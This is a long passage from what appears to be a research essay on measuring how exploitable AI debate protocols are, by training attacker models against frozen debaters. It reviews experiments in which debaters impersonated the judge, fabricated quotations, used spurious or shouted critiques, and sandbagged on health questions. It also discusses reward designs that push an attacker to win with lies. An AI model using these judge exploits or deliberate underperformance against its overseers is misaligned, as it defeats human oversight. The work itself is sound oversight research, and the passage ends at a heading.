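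Everything that affects the frozen debater's behaviour has to stay the same, because changing it would change the strategy under attack. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, one set of weights plays both roles, so researchers would make two copies, keep one frozen as the critic, and train the other only as a proposer. Training this attacker should be easier than ordinary debate training because its opponent never changes, so it doesn't need the compromises Kenton and colleagues made. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, spent only half of each batch on the proposer's solutions, and warned that the two roles might interfere with each other's learning.

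A new proposer is the right attacker for finding unrefuted lies, and a new critic for finding missed refutations and spurious attacks. Estimating NashConv requires training both separately.

The questions need reliable reference answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which describes experiments on code, logic and mathematics, reports that machine-generated correctness labels were often wrong. The researchers abandoned three datasets as a result. Wrong labels are especially harmful here because an attacker trained to win with false answers will learn to exploit them. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong. On those questions the true answer is marked false, and the attacker can easily win with it because there is nothing to refute. This could add up to two percentage points to the attacker's win rate without it ever arguing for a false answer. Researchers should therefore start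 by rechecking the reference answers behind the attacker's wins.

Using tasks that a computer can check reduces the problem, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses programming problems and grid puzzles. The questions also have to be hard enough that the critic can't solve them all itself, since a critic that can will probably refute most lies. Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that its debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly between one and four times in eight attempts. Results on these hard questions could be very different from the average over ordinary ones.

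The test questions should be new to the attacker, but its score on the training questions is also informative. An attacker that has learned a general trick will score about equally well on both sets, while one that has learned particular lies, such as the claim that 2047 is prime, will score much higher on the training questions. Those lies are still weaknesses in the debaters if they keep winning new debates on the same questions.

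When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, a model rewarded by an answer checker did considerably worse on new questions, while a model rewarded by the judge, with no critic, lost much less of its reward. They concluded that the ability to convince or fool a judge carries over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors on many questions. An attack that works equally well on all questions is therefore, if anything, more likely to be a judge exploit.

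### Where the attacker starts

The obvious starting point is a copy of the frozen debater. The copy already argues well and follows the debate format, so it will probably win some debates from the start of training.

An attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. In the first version of *Approximate exploitability*, an attacker that started from random weights learned to beat a chess program trained for 50,000 batches, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. The team blamed the lack of early wins, and suggested starting the attacker from a network trained to predict how the frozen program's games against itself would end. The chess program was far from unbeatable, since it couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above difficulty level 5.

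A copy of the debater has the same gaps as the original, which matters most for an attacking critic because it has to find the refutation. If debate training has taught the debater to answer honestly, a copy that attacks as proposer may rarely lie. A checkpoint from before debate training, or the base model (before any training to follow instructions), may produce a wider range of answers.

A model from another family is less likely to share the debaters' blind spots. It is also the better choice if exploration hacking is a concern, since a debater that withheld arguments during its own training might withhold them again as an attacker. But it may be weaker overall, and it needs some practice at ordinary debates first so that it doesn't lose just because it gets the format wrong.

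Researchers can screen the candidates before a full training run. If a candidate wins none of 300 trial debates with a false answer, its chance of winning any one such debate is probably below 1%, because a 1% chance would produce at least one win in 300 debates about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then have few wins to learn from. If the budget allows, it makes sense to train at least one copy and one outsider, since they are likely to fail in different ways.

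### What to reward

An attacker rewarded only for winning may stop lying. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they prompted the proposer to give wrong final answers but rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first the proposer followed the prompt, though clumsily, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, it ignored the prompt and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a proposer with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problems was the easier way to win.

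This is good news for debate training, but it means that a prompt can't keep an attacker lying. The reward has to do it. The simplest rule pays the judge's vote share *r* for a false answer and nothing for a true one. A softer rule adds a bonus *b*:

reward = (1 + *b*) · *r* for a false answer, and *r* for a true one

Suppose that on some question the true answer would win 80% of the votes and the best lie 60%. Lying earns the attacker more reward if (1 + *b*) · 0.6 is more than 0.8, so the bonus *b* must exceed one third. As *b* grows, the attacker's incentives move from those of ordinary debate training towards consistent lying. When researchers measure the result, they leave the bonus out and count votes and accepted lies separately.

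Rewarding the attacker for false answers creates a new loophole. An answer checker reads only the final answer line, so the attacker might argue for the true answer throughout and then put a different number on that line. A judge that misses the mismatch would accept the argument, and the checker would record a win for a false answer. Reading some winning transcripts early in training should catch this before it uses up the training budget.

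The judge's votes are also a coarse signal. If a lie has a 3% chance of convincing the judge on each vote, all eight votes will go against it 78% of the time, and the attacker will usually see no difference between this lie and a hopeless one. Arcadia Alignment used a finer score. It asked the judge for a single word, "yes" or "no", and read off the probabilities that the judge model gave to each:

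score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This finer score would register the 3% immediately, but it works only for a judge that answers without first writing out its reasoning. If the debaters trained with a judge that does write out its reasoning, switching judges would change the game they were trained to play. Researchers could use the finer score to guide the attacker during training and the original judge for the final measurement.

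### The rules and what the attacker may see

The attacker's wins count towards the lower bound only if it follows the same rules as the debaters. Under the turn order that Irving and colleagues set out, it can't speak twice in a row or after the debate has ended.

Word limits matter even more. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every question because the judge favoured long answers. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. A deduction is good enough for training, but an attacker might gain more reward by writing an extra hundred words than it loses through the deduction. In the final measurement, researchers should cut off any text beyond the limit or count an overlong turn as a loss.

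An attacker should also have at least as much room for private reasoning as the debaters. If it has more, the bound is still valid, but a win might show only that longer thinking helps. Kenton and colleagues' debaters think at length before each turn, in text that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. Arcadia Alignment's debaters had no such space, and its critics often named several flaws, realised that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them.

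The attacker can learn from the debates and verdicts alone, or it can also use the probabilities the frozen model gives to each possible next word. Poker researchers face the same choice. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, includes local best response, which requires access to the frozen program's strategy, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn just by playing.

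Transcripts and verdicts are enough to train a debate attacker. The probabilities help with rare events. If the frozen critic would answer "23 times 89" once in a million debates, researchers would almost certainly never see it in a transcript, but they can calculate the chance by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. (This covers only one exact wording, following one particular stretch of private reasoning, so the total chance of a refutation is higher.)

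Access to the model also lets an attacker try out statements on a copy before choosing one. The copy can be an approximation that takes less compute to run. In the Go and chess experiments in *Approximate exploitability*, the attacker planned against the frozen program's network without its search, then played against the full program. A debate attacker could similarly plan against a critic that replies without reasoning first, as long as the test uses the critic with its full reasoning budget.

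During a test debate, the attacker must not see the frozen debater's private reasoning, which is equivalent to hidden cards in poker.

### Four ways to search for a winning lie

Researchers can look for winning lies without training anything, and it is sensible to try the cheaper methods first.

| Method | What it changes | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions that a person writes | Lies that the model readily tells when asked |
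| Best-of-N sampling | Which of N attempts the attacker uses | Lies that the model tells at least once in roughly N attempts |
| Prompt optimisation | Instructions that a program revises by trial and error | Lies that become likely under some prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | Lies that the starting model almost never tells, if there are rewarded steps on the way to them |

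Best-of-N sampling generates several attempts, scores each one, and keeps the best. Arcadia Alignment calculated its effect from a pool of 50 answers per question. If the answers are ranked from worst (1) to best (50), the probability that best-of-*n* selects the answer with rank *k* is

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ

For *n* = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, about nine times the 2% for a random pick.

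Best-of-*n* can make a statement at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single attempt, because the statement must appear in one of the *n* attempts to be selected. If the starting model tells a certain lie once in a million attempts, best-of-50 tells it at most once in 20,000. Researchers would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the lie, and if the model never tells it, more sampling won't find it.

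Prompt optimisation can partly solve this problem, although it doesn't give the model skills it lacks. A lie that appears in one in a million samples under the original prompt might appear in one in ten under a prompt that suggests arguing from a pattern in small cases.

Like sampling, reinforcement learning has to start from things the model already says, but each update changes what the model will try next. Suppose a winning case requires a certain false answer, a certain supporting argument and a certain reply to the critic's objection, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. All three appear together about once in a million debates. If each part earns a few extra votes on its own, training can make them common one at a time. If only the complete combination earns extra votes, reinforcement learning has to wait for it to appear by chance, just as sampling does.

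An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can also apply what it learns on one question to all the others, whereas best-of-N treats every question separately. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the main limits of its method and suspects that full training would favour tricks that fool the judge on any question. Even so, on ten programming problems, using best-of-N to choose answers by the judge's score, with no critic, raised the judge's approval while the share of correct answers fell.

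Whichever method finds a lie, researchers have to score it again in fresh debates before counting it towards the lower bound.

### Starting in the middle of a debate

Many debates never reach the part the attacker needs to practise. Suppose the attacker gives a particular false answer in one debate in 1,000, and then finds the winning reply to the critic's objection one time in 100. If training starts from the beginning of the debate, the attacker wins this way once in 100,000 debates. If training starts just after the critic's objection, with the false answer already in place, it wins once in 100. Once the attacker reliably gives the winning reply, the false answer starts to win debates, and the attacker can learn to give it.

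Kenton and colleagues do something similar in ordinary debate training. They pick a turn at random and generate the debate once up to that point. They then generate several versions of the chosen turn, play each to the end, and train the model only on the turn that varied. The current model always generates the earlier turns, so training covers only positions that it reaches itself. Researchers training an attacker could deliberately choose positions that the attacker wouldn't reach on its own.

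Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, tested mid-game starts in two games where they could still compute exact exploitability, Kuhn poker and a card-bidding game called Goofspiel. They made each decision hard to carry out by requiring the player to walk across a grid to the square for its chosen action. A player who wasted a step forfeited the game. When the walk took 20 steps, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful in Goofspiel, but training that included starts from positions saved from 1,000 earlier games kept improving. The saved positions helped even though the players in those games had walked correctly but chosen their actions at random.

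Mid-game starts have a cost in games with hidden information. Lanier and colleagues demonstrate it with a game in which player 2 can't see what player 1 has chosen. These are player 1's payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1 | −10 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 11/13, and player 2 wins an average of 9/13, or about 0.69.

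Now suppose half of the training games start after player 1's move, from saved positions in which A and B are equally common. In these games, player 2 wins an average of 4.5 points by playing B and nothing by playing A. Player 2 can't tell these games from normal ones, so it ends up playing B every time, and player 1 responds by always playing A. Neither player can gain by changing strategy within this mixture of games, so their strategies are an equilibrium of the training setup. But player 2 loses a point in every normal game.

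Lanier and colleagues prove that any share of such starts, however small, upsets the original equilibrium of this game. When they drew every start from the saved positions, exploitability stayed above 0.7. They saw little sign of the problem in Kuhn poker or Goofspiel. Their remedy is to tell the players whether a game began normally or from a saved position, so that they can learn a separate strategy for each case and the strategy for normal games isn't distorted. With half of the games starting each way, this brought exploitability back down.

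An attacker can train from mid-game starts without invalidating the lower bound. The bound holds for any legal strategy τ, however it was trained, provided that researchers measure *u*₂(σ₁, τ) in the normal game. Distorted training might produce a worse attacker, which would lower the bound but leave it valid.

The same game shows why the measurement has to begin at the normal start. Freeze player 1 at its optimal strategy, and train an attacker as player 2 with half of the games starting from saved positions. The attacker learns to play B. Its average winnings during training are

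½ · 0.69 + ½ · 4.5 ≈ 2.60

This is 1.90 more than the game value, which wrongly makes player 1 look badly exploitable. The extra winnings all come from positions in which player 1 appears to have played B half the time, which it never does. From the normal start, the attacker wins 0.69, the game value, so the bound is zero, as it should be for an optimal player.

A debate attacker might similarly practise from a position in which the critic has already conceded. Winning from there is easy, and it is evidence of exploitability only if the attacker can also get the frozen critic to concede when the debate starts from the question alone. The hidden information in debate is the debaters' private reasoning. If a debater's later turns depend on its earlier reasoning, a saved position has to include that reasoning. If researchers use Lanier and colleagues' remedy, they should tell only the attacker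 how the debate began, because an extra line in the frozen debater's prompt could change how it argues.

### Controls

A second attacker should train with the same starting model, reward and budget, but with no critic to answer it. If the judge accepts the second attacker's lies on 45% of questions and the main attacker's on 20%, the frozen critic stops more than half of the lies that a trained attacker could otherwise get past the judge. If both figures are 45%, the critic adds little or nothing.

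When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, roughly 90% of answers impersonated the judge or the critic by about 30% of the way through training, and almost all did later. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Researchers can also show such answers to the frozen critic and let it reply. Any answers that still win use tricks the critic can't counter.

For an attacking critic, researchers can use a different control, which attaches the same objection to every answer, such as "the solution skips an essential step". If the fixed objection wins as often as the trained critic's objections, the content of the critic's objections probably doesn't affect the judge's decisions much.

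It helps to train the attacker with several random seeds. Runs that differ only in their seed can give different results, so one failed run is weak evidence that the debaters are hard to exploit. *Approximate exploitability* reports similar results from three separate runs of its failed chess attack. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but all three runs used the same method and probably failed for the same reason, so it is better to vary the starting model as well.

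Debates on the same question also tend to end the same way. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as independent made their own statistics overconfident. Eight debates on each of 500 questions make 4,000 debates, but if the results on one question have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only

4,000 / (1 + 7 · 0.5) ≈ 890

independent ones. Adding questions therefore improves the estimate more than repeating debates on the questions researchers already have.

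A second judge that the attacker has never trained against can read the same transcripts. If the attacker's lies win with the original judge but mostly lose with the new one, they probably depend on the original judge's quirks. If they win with both, the critic may have missed a refutation, or the judges may share a weakness, such as a preference for confident writing. Arcadia Alignment checked its main findings with three judge models from different developers.

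A second AI model is still a poor substitute for a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates made human judges more accurate. Most weaker language models showed no comparable gain, and in some settings debate made them less accurate. A lie that convinces two weak AI judges might therefore not convince a human judge who reads the critic's reply.

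People can test this by judging a sample of the debates the attacker won, without knowing the answer. Someone who knows the answer should then read the same transcripts, find the flaw in each lie, and check whether the critic mentioned it. The refutations need checking too, including the ones that worked.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows why. The task was to write a program that calculates how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposed program used a wrong formula. The judge gave it a 59% chance of being right after a critique that found no case where the formula failed, and zero after another that offered a counterexample. The counterexample was a network of three points in a row, starting from the middle. The formula gives 6 steps, and the critique claimed that the right answer was 4. The right answer is 5, because it takes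 one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic would therefore have made the same objection to a program that gave the correct answer.

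## What experiments with trained debaters have measured so far

As of October 2026, no one seems to have trained an attacker against frozen, debate-trained models until it stopped improving and published how exploitable those models are. Researchers have measured several things that such a test would involve, including whether newer versions of a debater beat older ones, how far a model can raise a judge's approval without giving better answers, and how quickly a critic learns to catch a frozen model that lies.

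### Win rates against other versions of the same debater

An early attempt to measure trained debaters' skill used a tournament. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted.

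Arnesen and colleagues had every saved version of their debater debate every other version, and turned the results into Elo ratings. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. More skilful debaters made the judge more accurate. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after debate training than before. The judge's accuracy did not rise with skill for models that had learned to persuade the judge without an opponent.

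A tournament like this gives a crude lower bound on the final version's exploitability, which is the largest margin above 50% by which any saved version beats it. But all the versions come from the same training run, and none was trained specifically to beat the final one. If the final version beats all its predecessors, the bound is zero, no matter how badly it would do against an opponent that used new strategies.

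Kenton and colleagues compared versions that were much closer together in training. Their debaters were roughly as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They matched proposers against critics from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run apart. Later proposers won more often against the same critic for about the first 40% of the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer for about the first 25%. After that, later versions were not consistently better or worse, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles.

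This comparison is more informative than the debaters' average reward, and it also gives a lower bound on NashConv. Suppose a critic loses 60% of the votes against the proposer from the same point in training and 63% against a slightly later proposer. The original pair's NashConv is then at least 0.03.

The later proposer is a weak attacker, though, because it has trained only a little longer than the proposer it replaces, and against a critic that was also changing. Once the differences disappear, self-play is no longer producing improvements, but a new attacker might still find some.

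Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same point as the win rates. The table shows the peak accuracy of the proposer's answers under three sources of reward.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. That figure is uncertain because it depends on a single training run with correct answers. The results after accuracy peaked are probably more important. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, developers who have no reference answers would therefore not have to guess when to stop training.

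These figures cover the answers the proposer chose to give, so they don't show how many lies the critic would have missed if a proposer had searched for lies it wouldn't catch.

### Runs that learned little, or unevenly

*When Debate Fails* reports an attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and trained separately on questions from the collection of stories that Arnesen and colleagues used. A stronger model ruled on the claims.

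Bob trained at every iteration, to reduce his Brier score:

(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability he gave to a subclaim, and *y* is 1 if the stronger model judged it true and 0 if not. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Alice trained only every fifth iteration, so she had at most 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim she was supposed to prove. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't learn reliably either.

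The paper attributes the results to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through gradient-based training. This might be right, but a simpler explanation could also fit the results: Alice barely trained at all. Her KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far her behaviour had moved, stayed almost flat, and the paper acknowledges that a frozen Alice would probably have behaved much the same.

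The set-up also differs from the theory because Bob learned to match the stronger model's verdicts, while the theory needs him to minimize Alice's payoff. Training a new Bob against this Alice would produce an exploitability estimate, but we would learn little about the protocol from it, since neither player had learned to debate well.

Even in a more successful training run, averages can hide a subject on which the debaters have learned very little. Brown, Kirch and colleagues produced such a case in 2026 by fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on every subject, then training it through self-play in debate. During the debate training, the prompt told both debaters to keep failing on health questions and to answer everything else normally.

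Accuracy recovered most of the way to the original model's level on other subjects, but much more slowly on health questions, where longer debates slowed it further. The debaters were bad at exploration hacking, even though these results look like a success. The judges tended to penalise debaters who tried to fail on purpose, and the judges agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others.

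Brown and colleagues found a different explanation by changing the mix of questions:

- Health questions normally made up about 14% of the training. When they made up half, the debaters recovered at the same rate on health and on everything else.
- When there were no health questions in training, the debaters hardly improved on health at all.
- When the researchers also removed the instruction to fail, almost everything the debaters learned on other subjects carried over to health.

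So the instruction had mainly stopped what the debaters learned elsewhere from carrying over to health questions. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting and say they don't yet fully understand it.

Average accuracy can hide a weakness in one subject. Suppose accuracy stays at 40% on health questions, which make up 14% of the total, and reaches 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 40% ≈ 74%. A best-response test could miss the same weakness if its attacker practised mostly on other subjects, so it makes sense to report exploitability by subject and give the attacker enough questions from each.

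### Judge exploits, with and without a critic

An attacker's wins may come from the judge's mistakes, and a model trained with no opponent shows how large this effect can be. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to give answers it had approved. Zhou calls this self-play, though the model has no opponent. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer without reasoning at length first.

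After two rounds of training on the judge's verdicts, the share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the approval rate hardly changed, so the rise came from training on the judge's verdicts.

A short calculation shows when this is likely to be a problem. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's overall approval rate is

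*p* = *a* · *t* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

and it exceeds the true accuracy by

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*) · *f* − *a* · (1 − *t*) ≤ 1 − *a*

A model that is right 20% of the time can have an approval rate at most 80 points above its accuracy, and Zhou's model came close, with a gap of 74 points. When Zhou let the model reason first, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points. Rewarding an attacker only for false answers pushes its accuracy towards zero, so the gap can approach 100 points if the judge approves nearly all its answers.

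Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not involved in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after the first round of training.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

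A lie that convinces a second judge from another company could therefore still be a judge exploit.

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one worked much better than adding judges. With this instruction, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou told it to recompute the answer and reject the proposed one if unsure. But this works only because the judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, whereas debate is meant for questions that the judge can't solve.

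Whether training found the exploit depended partly on luck. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both the model and the judge, the judge's approval rose sharply in three of five runs but not in the other two. A team that trained only one attacker could easily have missed the exploit.

Zhou notes that debate is a different mechanism, because an opponent can point out the error. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, adding a critic stopped the proposer from impersonating the judge, but the critic then developed tricks of its own. It sometimes pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

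In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe a critic that wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, this behavior became so severe that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They think judge exploits are the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players. The word limits they introduced may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

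They accept dishonest arguments from the critic as long as the proposer's first answer is right. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible, whatever the facts. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can read the solution and tailor its attack, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to make up quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more accurate, although the proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference.

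Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which debate training made judge exploits worse. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the debaters, and that limiting their private reasoning to 768 tokens to compensate made the set-up less realistic.

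The proposer's accuracy still rose in that experiment. Accuracy can rise under a harsh judge if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if it accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns four times as much reward on average, so training will push the proposer towards correct answers.

With a judge like this, a proposer that has never lied could still be highly exploitable in judge reward, because a new critic could win with spurious attacks.

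### Sampling as a stand-in for a best response

Arcadia Alignment avoided training altogether. From its pool of 50 answers per question and 50 critiques per answer, written mainly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it calculated what a stronger proposer or critic would have chosen. The calculation starts from the critiques and works back to the answers:

1. For each answer, give more weight to the critiques that lower the judge's score most, as if the critic had written *m* critiques and submitted the most damaging.
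2. Average the judge's scores using those weights. This is the answer's value.
3. Give more weight to answers with higher values, as if the proposer had written *n* answers and submitted the best.
4. Add up the weights of the correct answers. The total is the proposer's accuracy.

The method makes it possible to vary *n* and *m* separately without generating any new text. An ordinary critic has *m* = 1.

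The questions covered programming, formal proofs, and puzzles that involve finding the rule behind a coloured grid. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the tendency to favour convincing wrong answers on the programming and proof questions. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further with programming and the grid puzzles but made results worse on the proofs. A best-of-10 critic did not clearly improve the proposer's accuracy beyond what an ordinary critic achieved in any of the three areas. Results were similar on 30 more questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

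It would be wrong to conclude that a stronger critic has nothing to gain. The proposer's accuracy changes only if the critic changes which answer comes out on top. Here are some invented scores for one question:

| | After an ordinary critique | After the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lie | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The strongest critique lowers the true answer's score by 0.2 and the lie's by 0.4, so the critic earns much more judge reward. The proposer still gives the true answer in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't change. Arcadia Alignment measured accuracy because it wanted to know what debate would teach the proposer, whereas an exploitability test would measure how much the critic gained.

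The experiment also had limited power to detect a small benefit. A mild preference for stronger critiques can't change the ranking of the answers much, while a strong preference is noisy because it depends on a handful of critiques. Arcadia Alignment says its results don't settle whether a stronger critic helps, and suggests using harder questions or a much stronger proposer in future tests.

According to a follow-up comment on the post, writing more critiques could help either because scores can be averaged over them or because the strongest one can be chosen. Suppose the true answer scores 0.9 or 0.5, depending on which critique the judge reads, and a lie scores 0.8 or 0.4. With one random critique per answer, the lie wins a quarter of the time, when it scores 0.8 and the true answer scores 0.5. Averaging over many critiques gives the true answer 0.7 and the lie 0.6, so the true answer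 always wins. Using only the strongest critique of each answer also gives the right result, 0.5 against 0.4, but is no better than averaging. The comment reports that averaging accounted for most of the benefit in the real data. Choosing the strongest critique added little, except on programming questions where the proposer could reply.

None of Arcadia Alignment's debaters had trained for debate, so its results don't measure how exploitable trained debaters are.

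### Training one side against a frozen opponent

Kenton and colleagues briefly mention a preliminary experiment that is closer to a real attack. They trained a proposer in the usual way but used an existing model with fixed weights as the critic. The results were no better than those from training without a critic, and sometimes worse, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

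This is hard to reconcile with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic provides most of the benefit. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning lets a proposer learn over many debates what a particular critic tends to miss, whereas picking the best of 20 answers only selects from what the model would have written anyway. If so, a critic could look reliable against sampled answers and still be easy for a trained attacker to beat. However, the tasks were different, and Kenton and colleagues give no figures for this experiment, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

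The proposer was also frozen in their experiment with critics trained on the correct answers, which learned to classify solutions but were slow to learn to convince the judge. This result is limited evidence about exploitability for two reasons. The frozen proposer was an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model that had not gone through debate training. And the critic that had to convince the judge was rewarded for a correct verdict, so it had to support the proposer's correct answers as well as refute the wrong ones. An attacking critic would be rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer.

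Getting the judge to accept the truth was slow, and a critic also has to do this when it refutes a lie. Winning is much easier than that. Before the word limits, critics won by being long-winded.

Brown and colleagues ran a more controlled version in which they knew in advance that the critic could catch the lies. They prepared it as follows:

1. They asked Llama 3.1 8B a set of multiple-choice questions and kept only those it answered correctly.
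2. They told the model not to question claims about health, and collected its replies.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those replies without the instruction, so that accepting health claims became a habit. On other subjects it remained a capable critic.

A frozen liar then gave true answers to a random half of the questions and false answers to the rest. Reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for agreeing with the true answers and disagreeing with the false ones, so always disagreeing earned it nothing on the truthful half.

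The critic caught 56% of lies about health before the fine-tuning and 8% afterwards. It gradually recovered when trained with a judge that never made a mistake. Its last three measurements were 58%, 64% and 74%, and it was still improving when training ended after 6,380 steps. A control critic that did not get the fine-tuning had levelled off at about 90% long before then.

The percentages come from only about 54 questions, so the last rise, from 64% to 74%, amounts to about five more lies caught. The 95% confidence interval for the final figure is roughly 61% to 84%. The upward trend over the whole run is much clearer than the size of any one step.

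Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with less reliable judges. When the critic accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength *c* penalised it with probability *c* and otherwise rewarded it. The average reward was 1 − *c* for accepting the lie and 1 for catching it. When *c* was 0.1, accepting the lie gave an average reward of 0.9, so the critic had little incentive to switch to catching it. Catching the lie was still the best strategy at every strength they tried.

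Brown and colleagues tried judge strengths (*c*) of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned critic fell further behind the control as the judge got weaker. They can't separate the effect of the smaller penalty from that of the randomness of the rewards, because lowering *c* from 1 changes both. Two real AI judges, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, gave slightly worse results than simulated judges that caught lies equally often. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a real judge misses the same lies every time, in which case the critic would never be penalized on those questions.

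Brown and colleagues' choice of learning algorithm probably made recovery easier. GRPO, a common method for training language models, compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If the critic accepts the lie in every attempt, a perfect judge gives every attempt zero reward, and the critic learns nothing. Brown and colleagues used a variant that still discourages the failed attempts. An attacker that starts out losing every debate has the same problem, so the variant may help there too.

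The experiment resembles a best-response test because only one side learns while the other stays fixed. But the liar had never trained against a critic, and the critic only had to agree or disagree. The simulated judges already knew the correct answer, so nobody had to persuade them. In a full debate, the critic would also have to convince the judge by explaining why the claim is false, which was the slow part in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

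## What a failed search for an unrefuted lie proves

An attacker that convinces the judge of a false answer has demonstrated a weakness, and anyone can check this by replaying the debate. We learn much less if the attacker never succeeds. Its failure lets us bound how much that particular attacker can win, but exploitability depends on the best possible attacker, which may do far better.

### What 300 losses rule out

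Suppose a trained attacker argues for a false answer on 300 different questions and loses every time. As in the screening of candidate attackers, researchers can be 95% confident that its success rate on questions of this kind is below about 1%. For *n* losses in a row, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

so 3,000 losses put the rate below 0.1%.

Repeated debates on the same question provide less evidence here too. If the 300 debates covered only 30 questions, and every debate on a question ended the same way, the limit would rise to about 10%. Even a 1% rate could be serious, since it would mean 10,000 accepted lies across a million questions.

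Running more debates lowers the upper limit on the success rate only for the attacker being tested. An attacker that always supports its false claims with made-up calculations, which the frozen critic checks and refutes, would lose every debate, whether it ran 300 or 300,000. A different attacker that argues from patterns in small cases, as Alice did with 2047, might win 240 of 300 debates against the same critic. The results don't conflict, because they measure two attackers, one with a success rate below 1% and the other with a rate of about 80%. Similarly, in Go, Wang and colleagues' first attacker lost 1,000 games in a row to a patched KataGo before a newly trained one found another way to win.

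### Why a search can fail when the lie exists

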